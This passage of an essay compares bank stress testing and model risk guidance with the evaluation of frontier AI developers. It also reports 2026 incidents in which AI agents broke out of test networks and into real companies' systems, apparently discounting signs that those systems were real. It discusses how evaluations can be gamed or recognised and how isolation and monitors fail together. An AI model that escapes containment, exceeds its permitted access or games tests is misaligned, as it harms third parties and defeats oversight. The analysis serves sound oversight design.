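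The Federal Reserve adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr opposed. It will invite comment every year and average each bank's results over two years, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). The averaging begins in 2028 so that it uses only results from risk models the public has had a chance to comment on. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to roughly halve year-to-year swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (Bao, 2026), published by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

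Averaging makes planning easier, but it delays the response to new risks. If one year's test implied a buffer of 3% and the next year's implied 5%, the bank would need 4%. PwC's *Our Take* (2025) recorded that Barr made this objection to the original proposal in September 2025. He would rather stop using the tests to set capital by formula. According to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*, he would instead make the results non-binding and raise minimum requirements. Bao reported that Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, similarly wants supervisors to use the tests flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

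The history of OFHEO lends some support to Barr's warning. OFHEO's published test stayed the same while the mortgage market changed, and in 2026 the Federal Reserve left its own risk models nearly unchanged during a public consultation. But a one-year delay is very different from OFHEO's experience, and the Federal Reserve can still revise its scenarios annually. It will become clearer whether the new process causes stagnation when the Federal Reserve next wants to make an unpopular change. Barr will have been right if banks can delay that change for years.

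### Secret tests for AI

The AI case study firmly concludes from banking that evaluators should keep the details of their tests from developers so that nobody can build an AI model to pass them. It presents this secrecy as accepted best practice in stress testing and says that the Federal Reserve hid its risk models and, incorrectly, its scenarios. The scenarios were public, and the Federal Reserve had to send them to banks by 15 February each year, months before it announced the results in June.

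Timing did more than secrecy to stop banks from adjusting their holdings to suit the test. The test normally started from a bank's balance sheet at the end of December, so a bank that learned in February that the scenario included a crash in commercial property could not improve that year's result by selling its property loans. Asking for comments on a scenario before the starting date weakens this protection, so the 2025 proposal included a change to the starting date. AI evaluators could likewise reveal their tests only after the developer has handed over a fixed version of its model. The developer could then object to a badly designed question without being able to train that version on the answers.

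Banks seem to prepare for tests when they can. *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Cornett, Minnick, Schorno and Tehranian, 2020) compared tested banks with smaller banks that were not tested. The tested banks held back dividends around the quarter in which a test began and paid out more in other quarters. Large and small banks differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive. The case study nevertheless concludes that banks have mostly been unable to game the system. It cites research finding that regulators did not treat the biggest banks more leniently, but a bank can game a test without favourable treatment from its regulator.

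Credit ratings before 2008 are a closer parallel to a leaked AI test. Banks that created mortgage securities paid agencies to rate them, and knew the rating methods well enough to design securities that just qualified for the top rating. Those securities then lost far more than their ratings implied. AI developers who hire their own auditors could put them under similar commercial pressure, even if the test questions stay secret.

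Leaked test questions would probably do more damage in AI than published scenarios do in banking. A bank that prepares for a property crash by selling property loans has reduced at least one real risk, although it may have taken on another that the test does not cover. An AI developer could train its model to refuse 500 known questions about pathogens but not other such questions, which would improve the model's score while hardly reducing the danger.

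Full secrecy also causes problems. A developer that failed the test could not tell whether its AI model was dangerous or the evaluator had made a mistake. Outside researchers could not find faults in the test. Secrecy would not have fixed OFHEO's outdated mortgage data, and an evaluator that never had to explain itself might likewise keep using old questions for years.

Developers and the public therefore need to know which dangers a test covers, how the evaluator scores it and what result triggers restrictions. The exact questions can stay secret until the evaluator retires them. Publishing retired questions would let outsiders check the evaluator's work, and regularly introducing new ones would limit what a developer could gain from a leak. An independent group could review the current questions in confidence. These measures would not help with an AI model that can recognize a test it has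 never seen.

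## What supervisory exercises do when there is no loss history

The stress tests of Fannie Mae and of the large US banks dealt with falling house prices and recessions, which are common enough to have left records. Supervisors also worry about wars, cyberattacks and climate change, where records are thin or describe very different conditions. *Evidence-based supervision* (Buch, 2025) calls this a "risk assessment paradox", because many analytical tools rely on past data even when the aim is to look ahead. Buch chairs the supervisory board of the European Central Bank (ECB), which has tested banks against such dangers anyway. Supervisors don't estimate a probability in these tests, but set a starting point, such as the size of the loss or the longest disruption customers could tolerate, and ask banks to work out the rest.

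### The European reverse stress test of 2026

In late 2025 the ECB warned that extreme, low-probability events had become more likely than ever before. It chose a reverse stress test because these risks are so unpredictable, according to Insurance Journal's *Europe’s Banks Face ‘Unprecedentedly High’ Risk of Shocks, ECB Warns* (2025).

The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) describes an exercise in which 110 banks started from a set outcome, a fall of at least 3 percentage points in their CET1 ratio. About a fifth of them chose a larger fall. Each bank then picked the geopolitical events that would matter most to its own business. It traced their effects through financial markets, through trade and the wider economy, and through physical or cyber attacks, and used its own risk models to estimate the resulting bad loans and lost income. Finally, it reported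 how the same events would affect its cash and operations, and how its managers would respond.

The example bank, with 8 in capital and 60 in risk-weighted assets, has a capital ratio of 13.3%. A loss of about 2 on its company loans would be enough to lower it to 10.3%. If the bank loses 45% of what defaulting companies owe, roughly one in nine of its company loans would have to default to produce that loss. The managers would then ask what could cause that many defaults among their customers. A new tariff might be enough if many of them export cars, while a bank that lends to chemical plants would look at gas supplies.

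Banks could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would provide support beyond what they had already approved. Without this rule, a bank could describe a severe war scenario and then assume the government would pay its customers' bills, which would leave almost no losses to study.

The exercise didn't require anyone to estimate the probability of a war, but the ECB used past falls in bank capital to set the target. Over the past 15 to 20 years, in years when a European banking sector lost capital, the median fall was around 225 to 250 basis points. The ECB set the target somewhat higher and considered it conservative but not excessively severe. The banks also used data from past recessions in their risk models to estimate how many borrowers default when the economy shrinks. So the ECB could run the exercise without a history of geopolitical losses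 partly because it had a good history of bank losses from other causes.

### What the banks came up with

The banks' scenarios varied widely in severity, and the variation is hard to interpret. Suppose one bank's risk model takes 100 basis points off its ratio for every 1% fall in economic output, while another's takes off 30. The first bank reaches the target with a 3% fall in output, and the second needs a 10% fall. The second bank may have made safer loans, or its risk model may be too insensitive to the economy. The ECB notes both possibilities and says an insensitive model would be a cause for concern. Similarly, if an AI developer could find only a long chain of unlikely failures that led to a bad outcome, a regulator couldn't tell from that alone whether the developer was very safe or had missed a shorter route.

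Most banks translated their scenarios into losses sensibly, but some projected losses with no clear connection to the loans most exposed to the events in the scenario. A few risk models strangely showed loan losses falling under stress. Several banks projected little strain on their cash despite losing a large amount of capital in the scenario, which is hard to believe after the run on Credit Suisse.

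The ECB also collected the banks' plans for dealing with the crisis:

| Planned response | Share of banks |
|---|---|
| Strengthen IT systems and recovery from cyberattacks | 74% |
| Suspend or cut dividends | 59% |
| Reduce or stop new business | 50% |
| Tighten lending criteria | 47% |
| Sell loans or other assets | 40% |
| Raise capital from investors | 22% |

Plans that look reasonable for one bank may fail when many banks follow them at once. If 40% of the 110 banks, or 44 banks, all tried to sell loans in the same month, it is not obvious who would buy them. If half of all banks stopped taking new business, they would probably deepen the recession they were trying to survive. The ECB judged some of the plans too optimistic for this reason. No individual bank could have seen the problem, because it appears only when someone reads all the plans together. AI developers might similarly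 all plan to call the same few security firms or fall back on the same cloud provider.

Pielichata (2026), in *Crisis?*, criticized the ECB's exercise for failing to foresee the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, since some banks had focused mainly on tariffs. According to the ECB's final results, about a quarter of the banks included a Middle East conflict that closed the strait. The ECB had asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to it, which need not be the most likely one, so a bank with no exposure to Gulf oil could reasonably have chosen something else. Still, if an exercise lets participants choose the event, many will choose the one in the news.

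Grünbichler (2026) makes a more basic objection in *The ECB's geopolitical stress test needs a price*, arguing that only a market could set a price for insurance against geopolitical losses, and no such market exists. He is right that the exercise cannot supply a price, but the ECB hardly tried to get one from it. The results do not change any bank's Pillar 2 guidance, which is the extra capital a supervisor recommends but does not require. However, supervisors may count poor analysis against a bank when they assess its governance, so a bank that reasons badly about a war could face a higher binding Pillar 2 requirement, even though nobody knows what the war would cost.

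### Climate and cyber exercises

Earlier exercises fixed different parts of the problem.

| Exercise | Participants | What the supervisor fixed | Effect on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, climate, 2021 | Seven large banks and building societies, plus large insurers | Three scenarios, each lasting 30 years | None |
| Federal Reserve, climate pilot, 2023 | The six largest US banks | Storm damage to property, and two paths for climate policy | None |
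| ECB, cyber, 2024 | 109 banks | A successful attack on core databases | No change to Pillar 2 guidance; findings fed into the annual review |
| Bank of England, cyber, since 2019 | Volunteers from the financial sector | A disruption, and a time limit for restoring payments | None |

In the Bank of England's three climate scenarios, governments acted early, acted late and abruptly, or took no further action. Participants projected losses equivalent to an average drag on annual profits of about 10% to 15%. The projections varied widely between firms, partly because firms knew little about their customers' emissions and supply chains. Many banks planned to lend less to polluting companies, and the Bank of England warned that cutting off their finance too quickly could do more harm than good. The ECB similarly found four years later that sensible plans can interfere with one another.

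In its pilot, the Federal Reserve asked banks to consider a hurricane in the north-eastern United States, first with insurance and then, in a harsher version, without it. The banks struggled to find out basic facts, such as how the buildings were constructed and what insurance covered them, and relied heavily on outside companies' data and risk models.

Both central banks learned a lot about what data was missing, which is useful even if the loss figures are wrong. An AI developer asked to run a similar exercise might discover that it has no list of customers whose agents can change live systems. But while scientists can at least estimate how much warming worsens floods, there is no similarly reliable way to estimate the losses from an AI disaster scenario. An exercise that starts with such a scenario could easily end in a made-up number.

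The ECB's cyber exercise did not need a loss history because it asked about recovery instead of losses. It told banks to assume that their defences had failed and an attacker had damaged the databases behind their core systems. All 109 banks answered questions about what they would do next. Twenty-eight of them also had to carry out a real recovery test, and supervisors visited to check the results. The ECB concluded that banks had the right kinds of plans but still needed to improve them. The real tests are stronger evidence than the questionnaires because a backup that sounds excellent on paper may not work.

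The Bank of England measures disruption by time. It expects banks to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due, even after a severe incident, and uses cyber tests to check whether they could. The 2022 test used a hypothetical incident that corrupted retail payment data. In such a case, a bank that restarts before it knows which records are right may send people's money to the wrong place. The Bank of England accepts that missing the deadline can then do less harm than meeting it.

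That limit depends on how people are harmed when payments stop, such as through unpaid wages or house purchases that fall through, so supervisors can discuss it without knowing how often attacks succeed. A similar limit for AI might set how quickly a developer must be able to cut off an agent that is doing damage. The developer could test whether it meets the limit by timing the cutoff.

### Frontier AI in the exercises for banks

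Financial supervisors are now preparing scenarios about frontier AI, mostly because it has become so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury said in a joint statement in May 2026 that current models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do, at greater speed and lower cost. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors threats to the financial system, wrote to finance ministers in August that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern". *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that he asked financial firms and technology providers to prepare for more severe scenarios in which many firms, or a service they share, fail at once.

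The Bank of England will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 cyber and operational resilience test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how individual institutions and the whole sector respond and restore services. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high effect on their risks within two years. An industry group rehearsed the loss of a global cloud provider in October, and financial authorities planned a December exercise on coordinating their response to several simultaneous AI incidents. Central Banking's *Agentic AI's 'step change' poses systemic cyber risks* reported that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, had called in June for tests of disruption at several firms at once.

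AI may also be the subject of a broader exercise that covers markets as well as banks. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that AI was one option for the next system-wide scenario, but that nothing had been decided. The current scenario, on private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies.

Another line of work tries to produce evidence where there are no historical data. The Bank of England told Parliament in April that it was using simulations to study AI risks, including whether trading agents would "herd", selling together and worsening a fall in prices, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). A simulation can produce thousands of artificial trading days, but they are useful only if the agents behave the same way in real markets. PYMNTS's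 *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* quotes Breeden as saying that the work could also explore how the agents' objectives should take account of public policy.

The G7 finance ministers announced a similar plan in October. Citing the Financial Times, Kommersant's *Страны G7 проведут ИИ-стресс-тесты для банков* (2026) described it as simulated AI attacks on the countries' largest banks. InternetUA's *Країни G7 проведуть спільні навчання для захисту фінансової системи від кібератак* (2026) focused more on coordination between finance ministries and central banks, with private firms joining if the scenario calls for them. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reported that the officials had set no date. The G7's cyber experts had already simulated a large cross-border cyberattack in May.

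All of these exercises test the financial system's ability to withstand AI, and none tests an AI developer. A bank that does badly can repair its software faster or improve its backups, but it cannot change how an AI model behaves or who has access to it. According to Kommersant, the Dutch finance minister, Eelco Heinen, complained in Bangkok that a few countries own a technology that could hurt the whole world. Bank supervisors have a similar problem, because a few companies build the technology that could hurt the banks they supervise.

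### A reverse stress test for an AI developer

To run such a test on a developer, someone has to specify the outcome, and there is no record of past AI disasters from which to derive an equivalent of 300 basis points. A regulator could take a figure from legislation, such as the 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage in the Future of Life Institute's bill. But disasters of that size come at the end of a long chain of events, most of which would happen in hospitals or power grids that the developer knows little about. An earlier event works better if the developer can recognize it immediately and nobody would defend it as acceptable. The Bank of England's time limit is similar, since it marks an outcome that customers should not have to tolerate, however rarely it happens.

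Suppose a developer picks an outcome in which an AI agent alters a real company's computer system during a test of hacking skill. The company never agreed to take part, so even one case is unacceptable, and the developer does not need to estimate the damage. The developer then lists everything that must be true at the same time for this to happen.

| Condition | What should prevent it | Who would own the fix |
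|---|---|---|
| The agent has the skill to break into systems | Nothing, since the test is there to measure it | Nobody |
| Its task is to break into one | Nothing, for the same reason | Nobody |
| Some real system has a weakness it can use | Nothing the developer controls | The company running that system |
| The agent can reach the real system | Isolation of the test network | Head of test infrastructure |
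| It carries on after reaching the system | Instructions and training to stop | Test designer for the instructions; head of training for the AI model's behaviour |
| Nobody stops it in time | Live monitoring | Head of security |

The developer has to assume that the top three conditions hold. Relying on outside companies to have good defences would be like a bank relying on a government rescue. The remaining safeguards are isolation, monitoring and the agent's own restraint, and in theory all three have to fail before the agent does any harm.

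Engineers who study accidents call the smallest set of failures that is enough to cause one a *minimal cut set*. Here that set may contain only one failure, even though the developer believed it had three protections in isolation, the agent's restraint and live monitoring. If the test's instructions tell the agent that everything it can reach is part of a simulation, the agent has a reason to ignore signs that a system is real. A single wrong network setting then defeats both the isolation and much of the restraint. If staff read the logs only after the test has finished, there is no live monitoring.

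Different arrangements change the count:

| Arrangement | Fewest failures that suffice |
|---|---|
| Isolated network; logs read afterwards; agent told that everything is simulated | 1: a wrong network setting |
| The same, plus a separate check for outside connections before each test | 2: a wrong setting and a missed check |
| The same, plus a live monitor that can cut the agent off | 3: a wrong setting, a missed check and a monitor that misses it |
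| All of the above, but every safeguard uses the same list of permitted addresses | 1: a wrong entry in the list |

The last arrangement has the most safeguards but protects against this mistake no better than the first. Finding such a shared weakness requires people who know the systems well, but it doesn't require estimating any probabilities. A regulator could set a rule on the same basis, for example that no single mistake may be enough to let a test agent reach a real company.

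The number of safeguards is a crude measure, however, because it treats them all as equally good. Two independent checks that each miss one error in ten would together miss one in a hundred. A single check that misses one in a thousand would be ten times better, but it would count as only one safeguard. To compare these options, the developer needs to know how often each safeguard fails.

A developer can deliberately produce this data, unlike data on catastrophes. Its staff could secretly add a forbidden connection to a test network (with nothing real at the other end) and see whether the check finds it. If the check caught 59 such errors in a row, the developer could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 20, because a check that missed one in 20 would have a just under 5% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of catching them all. This would take a few weeks, whereas showing that a catastrophe has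 an annual probability below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 deployment-years. The result holds only for errors like the planted ones, and the staff who plant them may not think of the mistakes that people make by accident.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Something close to this example's outcome happened several times in 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the test instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Meta confirmed a similar case, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's case involved three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked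 three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Martin also lists evaluations at OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute in which models took unauthorized action against outsiders' systems.

A reverse stress test would probably have found the weak point in Anthropic's tests in advance. Any engineer asked how a test agent could reach a real company would soon think of a network that was not properly isolated. The engineer would then ask what else stood in the way, and an honest answer might have led to a second check or a live monitor. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions in these four cases, so someone watching live would have had a fair chance of noticing.

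The models' own behaviour would have been harder to predict. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A team doing the exercise in early 2026 could easily have assumed that the agent would stop once it recognized a real company, and counted this as a safeguard. Banks made the same kind of mistake when they assumed they could sell their loans in a crisis. The developer could have checked this assumption by placing convincing signs of a real company inside a sealed test and seeing whether the agent stopped. The result would have been useful evidence unless the model recognized that it was being tested.

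In the OpenAI case, by Kommersant's account, hundreds of OpenAI agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an agent can defeat the isolation, the skill being tested also threatens the test's main safeguard. Bank stress tests don't have this problem, because loans can't interfere with the risk model. A network that contained last year's AI model might not contain this year's, so a developer would have to repeat the exercise for each stronger model.

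Hindsight makes this look easier than it was, because the worked example starts from the outcome that occurred. A developer choosing its own scenario in January might have picked the theft of its AI model or help with a biological weapon, just as some banks picked tariffs and not the Strait of Hormuz. A bank can measure very different disasters by one figure, its capital, but a developer needs a separate exercise for each kind of harm. The method also works less well when the harm depends on what the public does, because a developer can list the connections out of a test network but not everything that millions of users might do with an answer.

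Choosing the outcome to test would have been much easier after the first disclosure at the end of July, because every other developer then knew of at least one worth testing. Each could have checked its own test networks within days. A regulator with access to all the developers could have required this, much as the ECB gave 110 banks the same target at the same time. It could also have compared the answers to see whether several developers relied on the same fragile protection.

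### Exercises that included AI developers

AI developers have taken part in looser scenario exercises. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident. Participants in a tabletop exercise talk through their response without touching real systems. More than 50 specialists from government and industry attended, including people from OpenAI and Microsoft. Scale AI hosted a second exercise in September, on a hypothetical incident in the financial sector. The agency used both exercises to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and government should share information about such incidents.

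Exercises like these are good at exposing practical gaps, such as when nobody has the right phone number or lawyers at two companies disagree about what they may disclose. They do not show whether a network is isolated or a monitor works, because participants can only describe the safeguards they believe they have, as in the ECB's questionnaires.

Other exercises explore where AI development as a whole might lead. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri, draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies. They found that races between the teams tended to be destabilizing and that good outcomes depended heavily on cooperation. The evidence is the facilitators' own observations, and players who know they are in a game about AI risk may expect a crisis and act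 accordingly. The game could still help a regulator think of outcomes that a developer would leave out if it drew up the list itself.

Neither the game nor the US playbook requires a company to fix anything. After the 2026 exercise, by contrast, ECB supervisors will raise each bank's weaknesses with it at their regular meetings.

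## What model risk guidance offers where losses cannot be counted

Some of the risk models banks used in the ECB's exercise gave results that made little sense. US regulators have told banks since 2011 how to catch such faults. Their guidance, issued in Federal Reserve letter SR 11-7, deals mostly with who checks an estimate, what they check and what the bank does when they find a problem. Very little of it requires a loss distribution. AI regulators could plausibly borrow it, because a developer that declares its AI model safe enough to release is also relying on an estimate that could be wrong.

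### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

The Federal Reserve wrote SR 11-7 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. The guidance's definition of a risk model covers any method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into numerical estimates. The inputs can be entirely expert judgement if the output is a number, so a scoring sheet that turns experts' opinions into a 10% chance of a lawsuit counts as a risk model. The definition excludes a memo that calls the chance "low", though the regulators wanted banks to control such methods rigorously too.

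Effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. To improve incentives, the regulators suggested linking reviewers' pay to the quality of their reviews. To judge influence, they suggested looking for cases where a review led the bank to change a risk model or how it used one. Complaints from a model's users are a poor substitute for review, because traders will object when a model overstates the risk of their positions but probably not when it understates it.

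Validation has three parts, one of which is checking a risk model's *conceptual soundness*. Suppose a bank uses a risk model to forecast mortgage defaults from borrowers' incomes, their down payments and local house prices. Reviewers ask why these factors should predict default and whether the loans in the historical data resemble the ones the bank makes now. They also change the inputs slightly to see how much the forecast moves. If a 1% fall in house prices doubles the forecast, the risk model is probably unstable.

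*Ongoing monitoring* begins when the bank starts to use the forecasts. Staff check that the data and the code still work as designed, and compare the forecasts with those from another method. They also count how often loan officers overrule the risk model. If officers often overrule it, or if their decisions usually turn out better, the bank probably needs to rebuild the model.

The best-known form of *outcomes analysis* is back-testing, which compares forecasts with actual results from a period not used to build the risk model. Before replacing one version of a model with another, a bank should test both against the same outcomes. Long-range forecasts take many years to check, so the regulators recommended early-warning measures in the meantime, but not as a replacement for back-testing.

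The most useful part of SR 11-7 for frontier AI is probably its rule for banks that lack the data for this work. If a bank cannot validate a risk model before first using it, it should record the gap, tell the managers who rely on the results and add other controls to compensate. If reviewers find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the risk model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it fixes them. Control staff should have the authority to impose these restrictions and may grant only temporary exceptions. This approach sets tighter limits for banks that know less without requiring them to quantify their uncertainty.

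Banks can also be more cautious by choosing harsher inputs or holding extra capital against model risk. The regulators gave no formula for the extra capital and warned that such caution can be an illusion. Picking an extreme point on a distribution does not help much if the distribution is wrong. Suppose a bank believes that 0.1% of its borrowers default in an average year when the true figure is 1%. Under the credit formula, with the same inputs as before, it holds capital equal to 1.2% of each loan. If it prepares for a year so bad that it comes once in 10,000 years instead of once in 1,000, its capital rises to 2.4%. With the right probability of default, the once-in-1,000-years standard would have required 6.1%.

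The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management measured its risk with value at risk and assumed that it could keep trading in a crisis. In 1998 it lost more than $4 billion in a few months. The regulators also worried that a bank might treat an added margin of conservatism as a reason not to improve its risk model.

### The 2026 replacement

The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 with a much shorter text, SR 26-2. According to the Federal Reserve's introductory letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance should matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The earlier threshold was $1 billion, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

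SR 26-2 concentrates on *material* risk models. A bank asks how much its decisions depend on a risk model's results and what it uses those results for. It then considers how likely the risk model is to be wrong, given its complexity, assumptions and data quality. A fairly simple risk model that helps set capital for a $50 billion mortgage book may deserve much more scrutiny than an elaborate one that plans branch staffing. If a risk model is immaterial, the bank may do little more than list it, monitor it and watch for changes that would make it material.

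The agencies also removed most of the pressure to comply. Non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act against violations of law and against unsafe practices caused by poor management of model risk. Orrick reports that SR 11-7 had led banks to invest heavily in compliance, and that the industry thought examiners applied it more rigidly than intended.

The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but describes them in much less detail. Orrick notes that it drops the passages on back-testing value at risk, comparing old and new versions, and analysing overrides. It also puts less weight on independence, judging validation by the rigour of the review rather than by whom the reviewers report to. This is sensible for a bank with only three analysts, but it also makes it easier for a large bank to justify having its reviewers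 report to the head of trading. A bank with an "urgent business need" can now use a risk model before validation is complete if it pays more attention to the model's limitations and considers extra controls. An AI developer racing its competitors would have such a need for almost every release.

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, from the guidance because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". They expect banks to choose suitable controls through their general risk management. Oddly, an old statistical credit score can therefore fall under the guidance while an agent that moves customers' money does not. Under SR 11-7, novelty was a reason for more control. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee attacked a wider set of policies that make it harder for examiners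 to criticize banks. She warned that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

### How bank regulators treat AI

In April the agencies said they would ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The request was still only planned on 9 July, when the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) discussed it, and the agencies do not appear to have published it since. The request would not bind anyone; the Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) explains that such requests only gather views before regulators decide whether to act.

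Meanwhile the OCC has gone ahead alone, announcing a framework for examiners on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a title that uses the US government's new term for all AI. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying each use of AI by what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given the AI and how closely people supervise it, more than by how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced AI model that only helps to draft internal documents.

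The framework also fills some of the gap SR 26-2 left, because it suggests that examiners may find parts of model risk management instructive for generative and agentic AI. Banks can adapt model risk checks to AI models that give different answers to the same question, or that a supplier keeps updating. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. But the framework sets no enforceable standards either.

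State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own playbook for inspecting AI, with questions, document lists and risk tiers (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners can do a good deal without new rules and already have some of the tools they need to check that AI systems operate safely. A group of state attorneys general disagrees with the federal agencies' decision to leave agentic AI outside their guidance and wants Congress to take the opposite approach (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

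Britain and Canada have kept AI inside their model risk rules. Supervisory statement SS1/23, which the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published in May 2023, defines a model much as SR 11-7 does but allows the output to be qualitative, so an AI model that writes an assessment of a borrower can count. It requires banks to consider how hard a risk model is to explain when they rate its complexity, and to make a senior executive responsible for the whole system of checks. Canada's Guideline E-23, which its financial regulator issued in September 2025, explicitly includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model and makes autonomy a factor in the risk rating.

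| | US SR 26-2 | UK SS1/23 | Canada E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | April 2026 | May 2024 | May 2027 |
| Main coverage | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks approved to calculate capital with their own risk models | All federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers |
| Generative and agentic AI | Left out | Covered if it meets the definition | Covered |

The Canadian rules have not taken effect, so nobody can yet say whether they work. All three sets of rules apply to companies that use AI, not to those that build it. SR 11-7 told banks to demand evidence and test results from their suppliers, and to rely more on their own tests when a supplier keeps the details secret. A bank can therefore refuse to buy an AI model it cannot check, but it cannot make the developer delay the release.

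### JPMorgan and the London Whale

In 2012, the year after SR 11-7 appeared, JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which pay out when borrowers default. The losses came from its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. Traders there had built such large positions that one trader became known as the London Whale. In January the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit for several days. The bank temporarily raised the limit, then approved a new risk model at the end of the month. The new model halved the estimated value at risk for 27 January, from $132 million to $66 million.

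JPMorgan's own investigation, published in 2013, found serious faults in the new version. It ran on a chain of spreadsheets, and someone had to copy data into them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which made prices look less volatile than they were. The model's developer had never built a value-at-risk model before, and the bank's reviewers did only limited back-testing. The investigation found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because the Chief Investment Office wanted approval quickly. The bank went back to the old version in May 2012.

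A second measure had given a much better warning, showing in early 2012 that the positions could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to the eventual loss. A US Senate investigation found that a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". SR 11-7 had told banks to investigate large disagreements between methods and predicted that users would be slow to challenge results they liked. The investigation also found that the bank had told the OCC about the broken limits and the new risk model, and that the OCC did not follow up.

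The bank had a review group and an approval process, but the reviewers lacked the time and probably the standing to reject a model. The same weakness helps to explain why banks short of capital have tended to make loan estimates in their own favour. The London Whale shows that a bank can follow much of the procedure and still approve a bad risk model at a very bad time. It does not prove that the guidance was useless. Regulators issued it to all the large banks at once, so there is no similar group of banks without it for comparison, and nobody can observe the losses that reviewers prevented.

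An AI developer would face the same temptation if its AI model crossed a danger threshold on an old test but stayed below it on a new one. The new test might really be better. The rule from SR 11-7 that SR 26-2 dropped would be useful because the developer would have to run both tests, show reviewers both results and explain the difference before relying on the new test.

### Inventories and limits on use

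A developer's safety assessment is the closest equivalent to a bank's risk model. It consists of the tests, monitors and arguments behind the developer's claim that an AI model is safe enough to use. The AI model itself is a weaker match because it mostly writes text or carries out tasks rather than producing estimates. If a test understates how much information about biological weapons an AI model can provide, the developer may release it with weak safeguards, much as a bank that underestimates defaults lends with too little capital.

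SR 11-7 expected banks to keep an inventory of risk models in use, in development or recently retired. A developer could list its AI models and its safety assessments in the same way. For Model X, the imaginary coding agent in Mehta's proposal, an entry might look like this:

| Inventory field | Entry for Model X |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Writing and testing code for about 400 researchers |
| Restrictions | May not deploy code by itself |
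| Relies on | The network's list of permitted addresses; a live monitor that runs on an older AI model |
| Known weaknesses | Less consistent on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions |
| Assessment valid until | Three months after testing, or the first new tool or change in training |
| Person who can suspend it | Head of security |

The third row could show that five agents depend on the same monitor. SR 11-7 asked banks to consider such shared dependencies because one error could affect several results at once. The expiry date would stop a developer from relying on an assessment after the AI model has changed. A developer can fill in the whole table without estimating the probability of any harm, although someone has to keep it accurate.

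Anthropic discovered how difficult that is when it looked for the break-ins that Claude models had committed during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what an AI model did) in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents but missed other transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident from January. The same outside partner had built all the tests involved. With a checked list of test environments, their builders and their connections, Anthropic would have known where to look. Copying the list from the design documents would not have helped, because those documents would have described the tests as having no internet connection.

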